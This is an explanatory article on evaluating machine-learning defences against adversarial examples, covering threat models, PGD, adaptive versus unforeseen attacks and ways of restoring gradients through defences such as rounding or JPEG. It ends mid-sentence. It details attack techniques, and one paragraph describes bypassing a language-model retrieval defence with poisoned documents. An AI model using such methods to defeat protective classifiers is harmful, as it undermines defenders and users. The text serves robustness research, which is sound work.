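# Adaptive attacks and unforeseen attacks on machine-learning defences

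## Perturbation sets, attacks and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. A typical case is a photograph with a change too faint for a person to notice, which makes an image classifier assign it to an unrelated class. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) mentions attackers who use adversarial examples to pass malware off as a harmless file or get advertisements past an ad-blocker, and researchers who use them only to learn how a model behaves in the worst case.

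A defence is any change to a model, its training or its input processing that is meant to prevent such errors. An attacker can beat a defence by searching the permitted alterations more effectively, using a method designed around the finished defence (an adaptive attack), or by making alterations that the defender didn't plan for (an unforeseen attack). Telling these apart requires stating exactly which alterations the attacker may make and being careful about what a measured accuracy implies.

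A classifier takes an input $x$, which for an image is a long list of pixel values, and computes one score per class. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) writes these scores, called logits, as a vector $z(x)$. The model predicts the class with the highest score. A loss function measures, as a single number, how badly the scores fit the correct label $y$. The most common choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to $y$. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes an input to raise the loss on that input.

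### Threat models and perturbation sets

A threat model is the set of limits on the attacker. Carlini and colleagues divide it into goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). The maker of a malware detector, for example, may care only about malicious files that pass as benign. Carlini and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness without a stated threat model is either impossible or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker with no limits could replace the whole image.

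For adversarial examples, the attacker's main capability is described by the perturbation set $S(x)$, the set of altered inputs that the attacker may submit in place of $x$. Some papers call it the attack space or the neighbourhood. The three examples below use CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so it consists of 3,072 numbers, here scaled between 0 and 1.

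The $L_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 contains every image $x'$ for which

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le 8/255 .$$

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change any value by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. The norm limits only the largest single change, so all 3,072 values may change at once.

The $L_2$ ball of radius 0.5 contains every image for which

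$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2} \le 0.5 .$$

This norm limits the combined change across the whole image. An attacker can change a single value by half the full range, or change every value by about 0.009, a little over two levels. Neither ball contains the other, because the single-value change falls outside the $L_\infty$ ball, while shifting every value by 8 levels puts the image about 1.74 from the original in $L_2$ distance, far outside the $L_2$ ball. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, adopted these two radii for CIFAR-10.

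Small rotations and shifts make a set of a different kind. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and, on CIFAR-10, shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction. With the centre of the image as origin, the pixel at $(u, v)$ moves to $(u', v')$, where

$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v .$$

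Three numbers, the angle $\theta$ and the two shifts, describe every member of this set. A slight rotation looks harmless to a person, but it changes the pixel values at most edges in the picture and can be very large in either norm.

The perturbation set must be small enough that the correct label stays correct after any allowed change. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of a set that is too large. An attacker who may change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, from which no classifier can recover the label.

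### Robust accuracy and its upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model $M$ classifies correctly no matter which member of the perturbation set the attacker submits:

$$\mathrm{RA}_S(M) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x' \in S(x)} \mathbf{1}\{M(x') = y\}\Big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, so the minimum is 1 if the model is right on every member of the perturbation set and 0 otherwise. On a finite test set, the expectation is a plain average over the test inputs.

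Because the unaltered input belongs to $S(x)$, robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy. Adding members to $S(x)$ can lower robust accuracy but never raise it. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) states the corresponding property for worst-case loss. A figure for robust accuracy is therefore meaningless unless the set is specified.

The minimum is also the difficulty. An $L_\infty$ ball in 3,072 dimensions has far too many members to check, and Croce and colleagues note that for $L_p$ balls the exact computation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general. In practice researchers run a search. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, keep the ideal and the search apart with two symbols. The ideal attack $P$ returns the worst member of the set,

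$$P(x, y, M) = \arg\max_{x' \in S(x)} \ell(M(x'), y),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. (They write $T(x)$ for the set.) The attack procedure $\tilde P$ is the algorithm that someone actually runs, and it returns whatever member it happens to reach. The accuracy under attack is then

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\tilde P}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{M(\tilde P(x, y, M)) = y\}\big].$$

How do the two accuracies compare? Take any one input. The procedure returns some $\tilde x$ that lies in $S(x)$, and the minimum of a quantity over a set cannot exceed its value at one member of that set, so

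$$\min_{x' \in S(x)} \mathbf{1}\{M(x') = y\} \;\le\; \mathbf{1}\{M(\tilde x) = y\}.$$

This holds for every input, so it survives averaging:

$$\mathrm{RA}_S(M) \le \mathrm{Acc}_{\tilde P}(M).$$

The derivation requires only that the procedure's output stay inside $S(x)$. Any such procedure, from a sophisticated optimiser to a random guess, gives a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, though the bound may be very loose. An attack whose output falls outside $S(x)$ gives no bound for that set.

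Finding one misclassified member of $S(x)$ proves that the model is not robust at $x$, but a failed search does not prove that it is robust, because the search may have missed one. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, contrast this with ordinary testing, where the error on held-out data is an unbiased estimate of the true error. The error under a particular attack tends to underestimate the worst-case error, and collecting more test inputs does not remove this bias. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between the true worst-case loss and the measured loss the model's "obscurity" to that attack. A defence can improve its score by reducing the number of adversarial examples or by increasing obscurity, for instance through gradients that mislead the search (gradient masking), and the score alone does not distinguish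 the two.

Since every valid attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, an evaluator can run several and count an input as correct only if they all fail on it. Suppose two attacks each leave 60% of inputs correctly classified. If they succeed on different inputs, the combined figure can be as low as 20%. AutoAttack, the ensemble that *RobustBench* uses, runs four attacks in turn, each on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) reports that individual attacks in the ensemble fail badly on some classifiers while at least one other still works.

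### Projected gradient descent

The most widely used attack procedure is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Despite the name it climbs the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value changes, and a network computes it by the same backward pass that it uses in training. For the $L_\infty$ ball the update rule is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_t} \ell(M(x_t), y))\big).$$

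The procedure runs as follows.

1. Pick a random starting point $x_0$ in $S(x)$.
2. Run the model on the current point $x_t$ and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move every pixel value by the step size $\alpha$, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.
4. Apply the projection $\Pi_{S(x)}$, which returns the point to the perturbation set if the step has left it.
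5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps, then submit the result.

For an $L_\infty$ ball, the projection clips each pixel value. If a pixel starts at 100 and the radius is 8 levels, its value may range from 92 to 108, so a step that would take it to 110 leaves it at 108. For an $L_2$ ball, the attacker scales the gradient to unit length instead of taking its sign, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation until it fits the radius. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack, takes a single full-size step from the original image.

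Mądry and colleagues attacked two fixed networks with increasing effort, and accuracy fell each time. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with an $L_\infty$ radius of 0.3, accuracy was 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD from one starting point, 91.8% under 100 steps, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 random restarts. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, it was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20. Because only the attack changed, each lower figure is a tighter upper bound on the same network's robust accuracy.

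How close PGD comes to the worst case depends on the perturbation set. For $L_\infty$ balls, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, and they conjectured from this that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Gradient search works much less well for rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues took an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with 92.62% accuracy on unaltered images and searched the same set of rotations and shifts in several ways. After 200 gradient steps, the classifier still scored 62.69%. Ten random guesses per image reduced its accuracy to 20.13%, and a grid of 775 combinations of angle and shift reduced it to 2.80%. They attribute the failure of gradient search to the many poor local maxima in the loss surface. Even 2.80% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the grid skips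 the angles and shifts between its points.

An attack that perfectly maximises cross-entropy can still miss an input that the model gets wrong. Suppose the model assigns one member of the set probabilities of 0.45 for the correct class and 0.55 for another, and assigns a second member 0.40 for the correct class and 0.30 for each of two others. The model gets only the first member wrong, but cross-entropy is higher at the second, so the attack would pick the second. Many attacks therefore use a margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, which is negative when the model is wrong.

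### What the attacker knows

PGD needs the model's gradients, so it requires white-box access, which means full knowledge of the architecture, weights and defence. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and may see only the model's answers to queries. One black-box method estimates the gradient from those answers by comparing the loss at points on either side of the current input. Another builds adversarial examples against a substitute model and submits them to the target model in the hope that they transfer.

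Transfer attacks can be weaker than attacks that use the target network's own gradients. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, 7-step PGD left 50.0% accuracy when it used the network's own gradients, 64.2% with gradients from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% with gradients from a copy trained on unaltered images. The network's accuracy without an attack was 87.3%. For a deterministic model, robust accuracy does not depend on the attacker's knowledge, because a misclassified member of $S(x)$ exists whether or not anyone can find it. The attacker's knowledge determines which attacks are available, and therefore how tight an upper bound they can give on robust accuracy.

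Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box evaluation as the default. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except a replaceable key is public.

### Adversarial training and certificates

Adversarial training turns the attack into part of the training procedure. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a min-max problem over the model's weights $\theta$:

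$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} \ell(M_\theta(x'), y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the ideal attack. PGD approximates it for each batch of training images, and the outer minimisation then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images instead of the originals. Their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images with normal training, but 87.3% with adversarial training. Robustness also depends on the quality of the inner search. When they trained with single-step FGSM at large radii, the networks overfitted to the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces and showed no robustness to PGD.

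PGD can miss the inner maximum, so adversarial training alone does not guarantee robustness. A certificate guarantees it for one input and one perturbation set, by proving that no perturbation in the set makes the model's answer wrong. The share of test inputs with both a correct answer and a certificate is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) computed the true value for some small networks. Their method relies on the ReLU, a unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. A binary variable can record which of a unit's two linear pieces applies, so the network and the $L_\infty$ ball can together be written as linear constraints with some whole-number variables. A solver then either finds a point in the ball where another class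 outscores the correct one, which is an adversarial example, or proves that none exists. The figures below are for one MNIST network at radius 0.4, converted here from error rates.

| Measure | Share of test images |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 73.87% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 60.78% |
| Robust accuracy (exact) | 51.02% |
| Lower bound from an earlier certification method | 37.51% |

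PGD missed adversarial examples within the permitted radius for almost a tenth of the test images. The earlier certificates, by contrast, failed to cover some images that were robust. Their method checks a region that contains all the outputs the network can produce and some that it can't. If the region contains no wrong answer, the proof holds; otherwise, the input's status stays unknown.

Exact verification takes a lot of computation. Tjeng and colleagues needed about ten hours on eight processors to cover the MNIST test set for a network of this size, and such methods often fail on larger networks. Carlini and colleagues point out that a certificate proves nothing about inputs that nobody has checked. It also covers only the perturbation set named in the proof, so a certificate for an $L_\infty$ ball does not guarantee robustness to rotations of the image.

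## What separates an adaptive attack from an unforeseen attack

An adaptive attack changes how the attacker searches for a perturbation, whereas an unforeseen attack changes which perturbations the attacker can use. Either can bring a defended model's accuracy close to zero, but each disproves a different claim about the defence. Researchers do not always use the two terms in these senses.

### Adaptive attacks

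Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence has been completely specified, by an attacker who uses knowledge of the defence and is "only restricted by the threat model".

A fixed list of attacks can't be adaptive, because an adaptive attack has to take account of any changes the defender makes to the defence after an evaluation. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on its test data, which is informative only if the developer hasn't already tuned the model to that data.

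They tested each defence under the threat model its own authors had stated, for example an $L_\infty$ distance of at most 0.031. It is often easy to find adversarial examples that exceed such limits and still look unchanged to a person, but only an attack within the limits shows that the original claim was wrong. Their example of a complete claim is 90% accuracy at $L_\infty$ distances up to 0.031 when the attacker has full white-box access. An attack that changes pixels by 0.05 does not disprove that claim, however low the model's accuracy falls.

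A threat model can restrict what the attacker knows as well as which perturbations are allowed. For randomised defences, Athalye and colleagues let the attacker know the distribution of the random choices but not the choices themselves. An attacker who learned the choices would exceed the threat model even if every perturbation stayed within the allowed set. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on computing power, however. A defence is not more robust just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

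Off-the-shelf attacks don't meet this definition, even when they are state of the art. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers developed and tuned existing attacks against existing defences, so there is a good chance they will work poorly against a new one. Whether an attack is adaptive therefore depends on the defence it targets. SABRE is a defence that preprocesses images before classifying them, and its developers wrote that it was robust to adaptive attacks. Carlini (2024) writes in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* that they meant AutoAttack did no better against it than PGD, and that they told him SABRE was intended to resist only the attacks considered in their paper. He replies that no attack is adaptive in isolation. AutoAttack is a fixed ensemble that predates SABRE, so nobody could have designed it around SABRE.

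An adaptive attack can be very simple. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) studies a defence for language models that look up documents before answering, where an attacker may plant poisoned documents. Its attack, which the paper calls "adaptive but minimal", does no optimisation, sends no queries to a model and reuses poisoned text from earlier work. It gets past the defence because the attacker has read the specification and knows to leave out a string. The paper says that its results don't establish the worst case for the defence, since far stronger attackers exist.

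*The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) separates two meanings of "adaptive". Conventionally, an "adapted" attack uses full knowledge of the defence and the tools to bypass it. "Adaptive control" means tuning an attack's existing settings, such as its number of steps. The paper gives the example of a defence based on the similarity between inputs, which an attacker can evade by rotating or shifting the image. Adding these transformations adapts the attack to the defence, but it may also change the perturbation set. If the attacker's final image lies outside the stated set, the attack is no longer adaptive in the sense of Athalye and colleagues.

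### Three meanings of "unforeseen"

The term "unforeseen attack" dates from 2019, when OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* announced a method for testing classifiers on attacks "not seen during training". It described these as attacks that the model's designers had not foreseen. Taken literally, this description also covers adaptive attacks. For example, a defender might train and test a model with PGD, and an attacker might then write a new search of the same $L_\infty$ ball that gets around one of the defence's components. This attack was not used in training, and the model's designers did not foresee it.

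The rest of the announcement shows that OpenAI meant something narrower. The method tests a model on "a new held-out type of distortion", such as fog or elastic warping, and the motivating examples are fake eyeglasses and adversarial stickers. All of these change the set of inputs the attacker may submit.

"Not seen during training" is ambiguous because adversarial training involves both a set of allowed perturbations and an attack algorithm that searches it. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) observes that the training uses only the algorithm, with no explicit knowledge of the set. A network trained on single-step FGSM has therefore never seen PGD, even if both attacks search the same ball. When such a network fails against PGD, as the large-radius networks of Mądry and colleagues did, the 2019 wording, taken literally, would classify PGD as an unforeseen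 attack.

The paper behind the announcement, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019), received a formal definition in its 2023 version. An adversary $A$ has its own perturbation set $S^A(x)$ for each input, and unforeseen robustness is the model's average robust accuracy over a distribution $\mathcal{A}$ of adversaries:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,A\sim\mathcal{A}}\Big[\min_{x' \in S^A(x)} \mathbf{1}\{M(x') = y\}\Big].$$

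The minimum is taken over the whole set and the formula does not specify a search algorithm, so replacing PGD with a better search does not create a new adversary. Kaufmann and colleagues add two rules for the defender. The defence may not use the adversaries that will appear in the test, and it must allow attackers to compute gradients, a rule aimed at defences that mask them. The attackers have white-box access and optimise their distortions with PGD, so an unforeseen attack in this sense can still use detailed knowledge of the model. ImageNet-UA, the benchmark built on this definition, has eight core distortions.

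Dai and colleagues (2022) say that nobody had formally defined "unforeseen attack", and they propose a stricter definition because earlier tests of "unforeseen" attacks were not always harder than the training. They call the perturbation set available in training the source $S$ and the attacker's set the target $T$. The attacker is unforeseen if $T(x)$ strictly contains $S(x)$ for almost every input, and foreseen if $T(x)$ lies within $S(x)$. One defence they discuss had trained on images that were close to the original under LPIPS, a measure of perceived similarity. That training attack was the strongest in the evaluation, and its set already contained a large portion of the supposedly unforeseen ones.

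The strict version does not cover the many pairs of sets that overlap without either containing the other. The table compares the definitions on four changes, starting from a defence designed for the $L_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| What the attacker changes | 2019 wording, read literally | Held-out set (2023) | Strict superset (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new search of the same ball | Unforeseen | Not unforeseen | Not unforeseen |
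| The $L_2$ ball of radius 0.5 instead | Unforeseen | Unforeseen | Neither foreseen nor unforeseen |
| The original ball plus rotated copies of the image | Unforeseen | Unforeseen | Unforeseen |
| An $L_\infty$ ball of radius 16/255 | Depends on whether a new radius makes a new attack | Depends on the same question | Unforeseen |

The 2022 definition suits mathematical analysis because the worst-case loss on a superset is never lower than on the original set. The held-out definition is closer to how experimenters work, since they usually train on one kind of distortion and test on others. Both definitions exclude a new search of the original set, which the literal 2019 wording includes.

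The word "adaptive" can cause the same confusion. In *Position*, Dai and colleagues describe robustness as a game in which the defender designs a defence for a known perturbation set, then the attacker picks a search procedure. The attacker may use information about the defence but must return an input from that set, as in Athalye and colleagues' definition. The paper later introduces an "adaptive attacker knowledge set", a list of the perturbation sets the attacker currently knows about. This list grows as the attacker discovers new sets, so "adaptive" in this term refers to changing the set.

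An attack that responds to a finished defence can be either adaptive or unforeseen. Kaufmann and colleagues, for example, motivate their work with advertisers who perturb an ad's pixels to defeat ad-blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. Whether this attack is adaptive or unforeseen depends on whether the new ads stay within the alterations that the ad-blocker was supposed to handle.

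Counting "attack types" can hide the distinction. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests models on 23 types of perturbation, but twelve of these come from running the four AutoAttack procedures on each of three $L_p$ balls, so they cover only three perturbation sets. Running four procedures on one ball gives four upper bounds on the same robust accuracy, without testing the model on a new kind of change.

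### A worked example with two pixels

In a two-pixel example, the defence rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.1, with exact halves going up. The classifier then subtracts the second rounded pixel from the first and outputs A if this margin is at least 0 and B otherwise. The input (0.62, 0.48), whose correct label is A, rounds to (0.6, 0.5), so the margin is 0.1 and the output is correct.

Suppose the defender claims that the model is robust at this input for an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.08. The first pixel may then range from 0.54 to 0.70 and the second from 0.40 to 0.56. An attacker runs PGD to push the margin below zero. A tiny change to either pixel almost never changes its rounded value, so the gradient is zero. PGD multiplies its step size by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so it stays at its starting point. If that point is the original input, the model appears robust.

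An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing the gradient and put it back when checking the answer. This is the simplest form of BPDA, a technique Athalye and colleagues introduced for defences with unusable gradients. It replaces rounding with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. This is a reasonable approximation because rounding changes a pixel by at most 0.05. The gradient of the margin then becomes (1, −1), so the attacker lowers the first pixel and raises the second. The table shows the attack with a step size of 0.02.

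| Step | Input | After rounding | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.62, 0.48) | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.1 | A |
| 1 | (0.60, 0.50) | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.1 | A |
| 2 | (0.58, 0.52) | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.1 | A |
| 3 | (0.56, 0.54) | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.1 | A |
| 4 | (0.54, 0.56) | (0.5, 0.6) | −0.1 | B |

For three steps the model's output does not change, so an attacker relying on it would have no sign of progress. After the fourth step, both pixels have crossed a rounding boundary and the answer is wrong. The final input is exactly 0.08 from the original in $L_\infty$ distance, so it is within the budget and the defender's claim is false.

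Random sampling can find such an input as well, though slowly. To get the answer B, the first pixel must round to 0.5 and the second to 0.6, so the first must lie between 0.54 and 0.55 and the second between 0.55 and 0.56. Each interval is 0.01 wide out of a permitted range of 0.16, so a random draw hits both with probability

$$\frac{0.01}{0.16}\times\frac{0.01}{0.16} = \frac{1}{256}.$$

PGD with random starting points gets one such draw per restart, because it never moves from the starting point. Twenty restarts would succeed about 7.5% of the time. Athalye and colleagues suggest drawing 100,000 or more random points as a check on gradient-based attacks, and 100,000 draws here would yield about 390 adversarial examples. The check gets weaker as the number of pixels that must land in intervals of this size at once grows. If an error required ten, the chance per draw would be about one in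 a trillion.

The misclassified inputs were in the ball before anyone designed the adaptive attack. One release of SABRE failed in much the same way as the two-pixel model. It rounded its inputs to one of eight levels, which made the gradient exactly zero, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD appeared to be 90%. Carlini disabled the rounding during the attack, restored it for the final evaluation, and measured 0% accuracy.

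Now suppose the defender claims robustness only for a budget of 0.02. The first pixel can range from 0.60 to 0.64, which always rounds to 0.6, and the second from 0.46 to 0.50, which rounds to 0.5, so every permitted input gets the answer A. This calculation is a certificate that no adaptive attack within that budget can succeed, whatever the attacker knows about the defence. The same holds for any budget up to 0.07, because the answer cannot change until the first pixel falls below 0.55.

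An attacker can still defeat the model by swapping the two pixels. Assume that a swap does not change the true label, just as a mirror image of a cat still shows a cat. The swapped input is (0.48, 0.62), which rounds to (0.5, 0.6) and gets the answer B. Each pixel has changed by 0.14, seven times the budget of 0.02, so the defender's claim still holds. The attack also uses no gradient and no knowledge of the rounding.

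Whether the swap matters depends on what the attacker can do in practice. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) describes an attacker who receives an input and may alter it in any way that preserves its content. Researchers working on defences often assume instead that the alteration must be imperceptible. The two-pixel model with a budget of 0.02 withstands every small change to this input but fails against a larger one that preserves its content.

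### What success and failure prove

Suppose a defender measures accuracy by running a procedure $\tilde P$ on the stated set $S$, and an attacker later uses a larger set $T$ that contains $S$. The gap between the measured accuracy and the robust accuracy on $T$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\tilde P}(M) - \mathrm{RA}_T(M) = \big[\mathrm{Acc}_{\tilde P}(M) - \mathrm{RA}_S(M)\big] + \big[\mathrm{RA}_S(M) - \mathrm{RA}_T(M)\big].$$

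Neither bracket can be negative. The first is the error of the search, and the second is the added loss from enlarging the set. A better attack on $S$ can reveal the error in the first bracket but doesn't affect the second. Dai and colleagues (2022) split a related gap into the effect of changing the threat model and the effect of having only a finite sample of data. Their formula uses the worst-case loss on each set, so it has no term for a weak search.

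On the two-pixel input, each accuracy is either 1 or 0. With a budget of 0.08, the first bracket is 1 because plain PGD, started from the original input, fails to find an existing adversarial example. With a budget of 0.02, the first bracket is 0, and the second is 1 if the attacker may also swap the pixels.

An attacker can choose the set and the search independently, so they can also run an adapted search on a new set. The four combinations support the following conclusions for a single input.

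| | Standard search | Search adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Stated set | Success: the model is not robust at this input. Failure: weak evidence of robustness, because gradient masking would give the same result. | Success: the model is not robust at this input, and any earlier failure on it was a failure of the search. Failure: better evidence of robustness, but no proof. |
| New set | Success: the model is not robust to the new set at this input. The claim for the stated set stands unless the altered input also belongs to that set. Failure: weak evidence about the new set. | Success: the same conclusion as for a standard search. Failure: better evidence about the new set, but no proof. |

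A successful attack is equally strong evidence against a defence however it was found, so the quality of the search matters only when an attack fails. An attack labelled adaptive may still be weak. Tramèr and colleagues discuss a defence paper whose adaptive attack did about as well as an attack that ignored the defence. They treat this as a warning sign, since using knowledge of the defence should almost always help substantially. The paper described the attack as averaging several adversarial examples from PGD, each already ineffective. Tramèr and colleagues suggest averaging the gradients at every step instead.

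One adversarial example refutes a claim about one input, but a claim of 90% robust accuracy on a test set is false only if attacks covered by the claim succeed on more than 10% of the inputs, counting those the model already gets wrong. If a paper reports only that 90% of inputs withstood 40 steps of PGD, a stronger attack that succeeds on many more inputs shows that this figure was a poor estimate of robust accuracy, though the measurement is still correct.

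If a defence is claimed to be robust only to a specified set of alterations, an attack outside that set cannot refute the claim. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to be robust to $L_2$ distances of up to 1.5. Finding adversarial examples with an $L_\infty$ distance below 0.1 would be useful research, since they may show that the defence has little practical value, but this "is not a break of the defense". A claim of general robustness to adversarial examples specifies no such set, so a new kind of alteration counts directly against it. For defences proposed as general, Carlini and colleagues recommend testing broader threat models, including rotations, shifts and common image corruptions.

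An adversarial example in the stated set also belongs to every larger set that contains it, so an adaptive attack that breaks the defence on the stated set also breaks it on those larger sets. An attack on a larger set breaks the defence on the stated set only if the altered input lies within the stated set. Carlini and colleagues use a similar argument to defend research on $L_p$ balls, though they concede that these match real threats poorly. They argue that a model that fails on these small sets will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too, but that success on the small sets doesn't guarantee success under those models.

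## How non-differentiable defences stop gradient search and how attackers restore it

PGD takes the direction of each step from the model's gradient. A defence can therefore stop it by making the gradient useless, even if the defence removes no adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking, and Uesato and colleagues point out that it is trivial to do. For example, a defence can replace a network's class probabilities with a hard maximum, which gives 1 to the highest-scoring class and 0 to the others. The predicted class stays the same for every input, so robust accuracy doesn't change either. But the output is now constant except where the prediction changes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

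Gradient masking can arise in training, when a network learns weights whose gradients point the wrong way, but Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" only for masking that follows necessarily from the design of the defence. They distinguish three kinds: shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding.

The chain rule shows where each kind comes from. Many defences put a preprocessor $g$ in front of an ordinary classifier $f$, so the defended model computes $f(g(x))$. The gradient of its loss is

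$$\nabla_x\, \ell(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)^\top\, \nabla_u\, \ell(f(u), y)\big|_{u = g(x)} .$$

The Jacobian $J_g(x)$ gives the rate at which each output of $g$ changes with each input value. The other factor in the gradient comes from the ordinary classifier and is usually usable. Gradient search can fail when $J_g$ is zero or undefined, when it changes at random from one run to the next, or when it is a product of so many matrices that it becomes extremely small or extremely large.

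Attackers can repair the search without touching the rest of PGD. Write the update as

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\big(x_t + \alpha\, d_t\big),$$

where $d_t$ is the direction of the step. Standard PGD on an $L_\infty$ ball uses the sign of the gradient for $d_t$, and most of the repairs below simply compute $d_t$ in another way. The definition of $S(x)$ mentions neither the model nor the gradient, so a new choice of $d_t$ cannot add members to it. At the end, the attacker submits the final image to the real defence, preprocessor included.

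### Shattered gradients

A shattered gradient is one that does not exist or is incorrect. A rounding function, for example, is flat between jumps, so its derivative there is zero. PGD therefore stays where it started, as in the two-pixel example, even if the model gives a wrong answer just past the next jump. JPEG compression has the same effect because it rounds numbers that describe the image.

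A gradient can also exist but be a poor guide for an attack. Tramèr and colleagues describe k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps the $k$ largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can change which activations are kept, and the model's scores then jump. The gradient is accurate only within the small smooth region around the current input, and a PGD step usually lands outside that region.

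Athalye and colleagues ran into a related problem with a detector that flags inputs by their distances to their nearest neighbours in a batch of clean data. The detector's score is differentiable, but its gradient only accounts for the current neighbours, and the image the attacker wants may have different neighbours. Attacks that used gradient descent to lower the score got stuck. Athalye and colleagues instead left the detector out of the search and generated images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector passed most of these images as benign.

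Numerical faults can shatter gradients without anyone intending it. For cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of class $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j} = p_j - \mathbf{1}\{j = y\},$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $j$. When the model is almost certain of the correct class, every one of these derivatives is close to zero, and the computer's limited precision can wipe out what remains. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked classifiers for scanned ballots and found that all the iterative attacks it tried with cross-entropy stalled on one network, a ResNet-20. In one test, a variant of PGD with momentum left 16% accuracy even though it could change every pixel to any value. With no limit on the perturbation, a working attack should leave none.

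Attackers can fix this by using a different loss, the margin between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class. Its derivative is 1 with respect to the first score and −1 with respect to the second, however confident the model is.

### Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation

Defenders usually design a preprocessor to remove perturbations while leaving clean images nearly unchanged, so $g(x) \approx x$. The identity function can then stand in for $g$ when the attacker computes the gradient, as it did for rounding in the two-pixel example. The Jacobian of the identity is the identity matrix, which drops out of the chain rule and leaves

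$$\nabla_x\, \ell(f(g(x)), y) \approx \nabla_u\, \ell(f(u), y)\big|_{u = g(x)} .$$

In practice, the attacker repeats three operations:

1. Run the real preprocessor on the current image $x_t$ to get $u = g(x_t)$.
2. Run the classifier on $u$ and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $u$.
3. Apply that gradient to $x_t$ as if it were the gradient there, then project the result back into the perturbation set.

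Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut the straight-through estimator. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) implements it for JPEG in a few lines of code. The forward function encodes and decodes the image, and the backward function returns the incoming gradient unchanged. The gradient is inexact at every step, but Athalye and colleagues report that the errors average out well enough over many iterations to produce adversarial examples.

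The identity is one choice of stand-in. In the general form of BPDA, the attacker picks any differentiable function $s$ that approximates the troublesome component and uses its Jacobian instead:

$$\nabla_x\, \ell(f(g(x)), y) \approx J_s(x)^\top\, \nabla_u\, \ell(f(u), y)\big|_{u = g(x)} .$$

The same substitution works for a layer in the middle of a network. It can also help with differentiable components whose true gradient is not useful.

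Thermometer encoding needs the general form, because its output does not even have the same shape as its input. It replaces each pixel value $x$ between 0 and 1 with a string of $l$ bits, where

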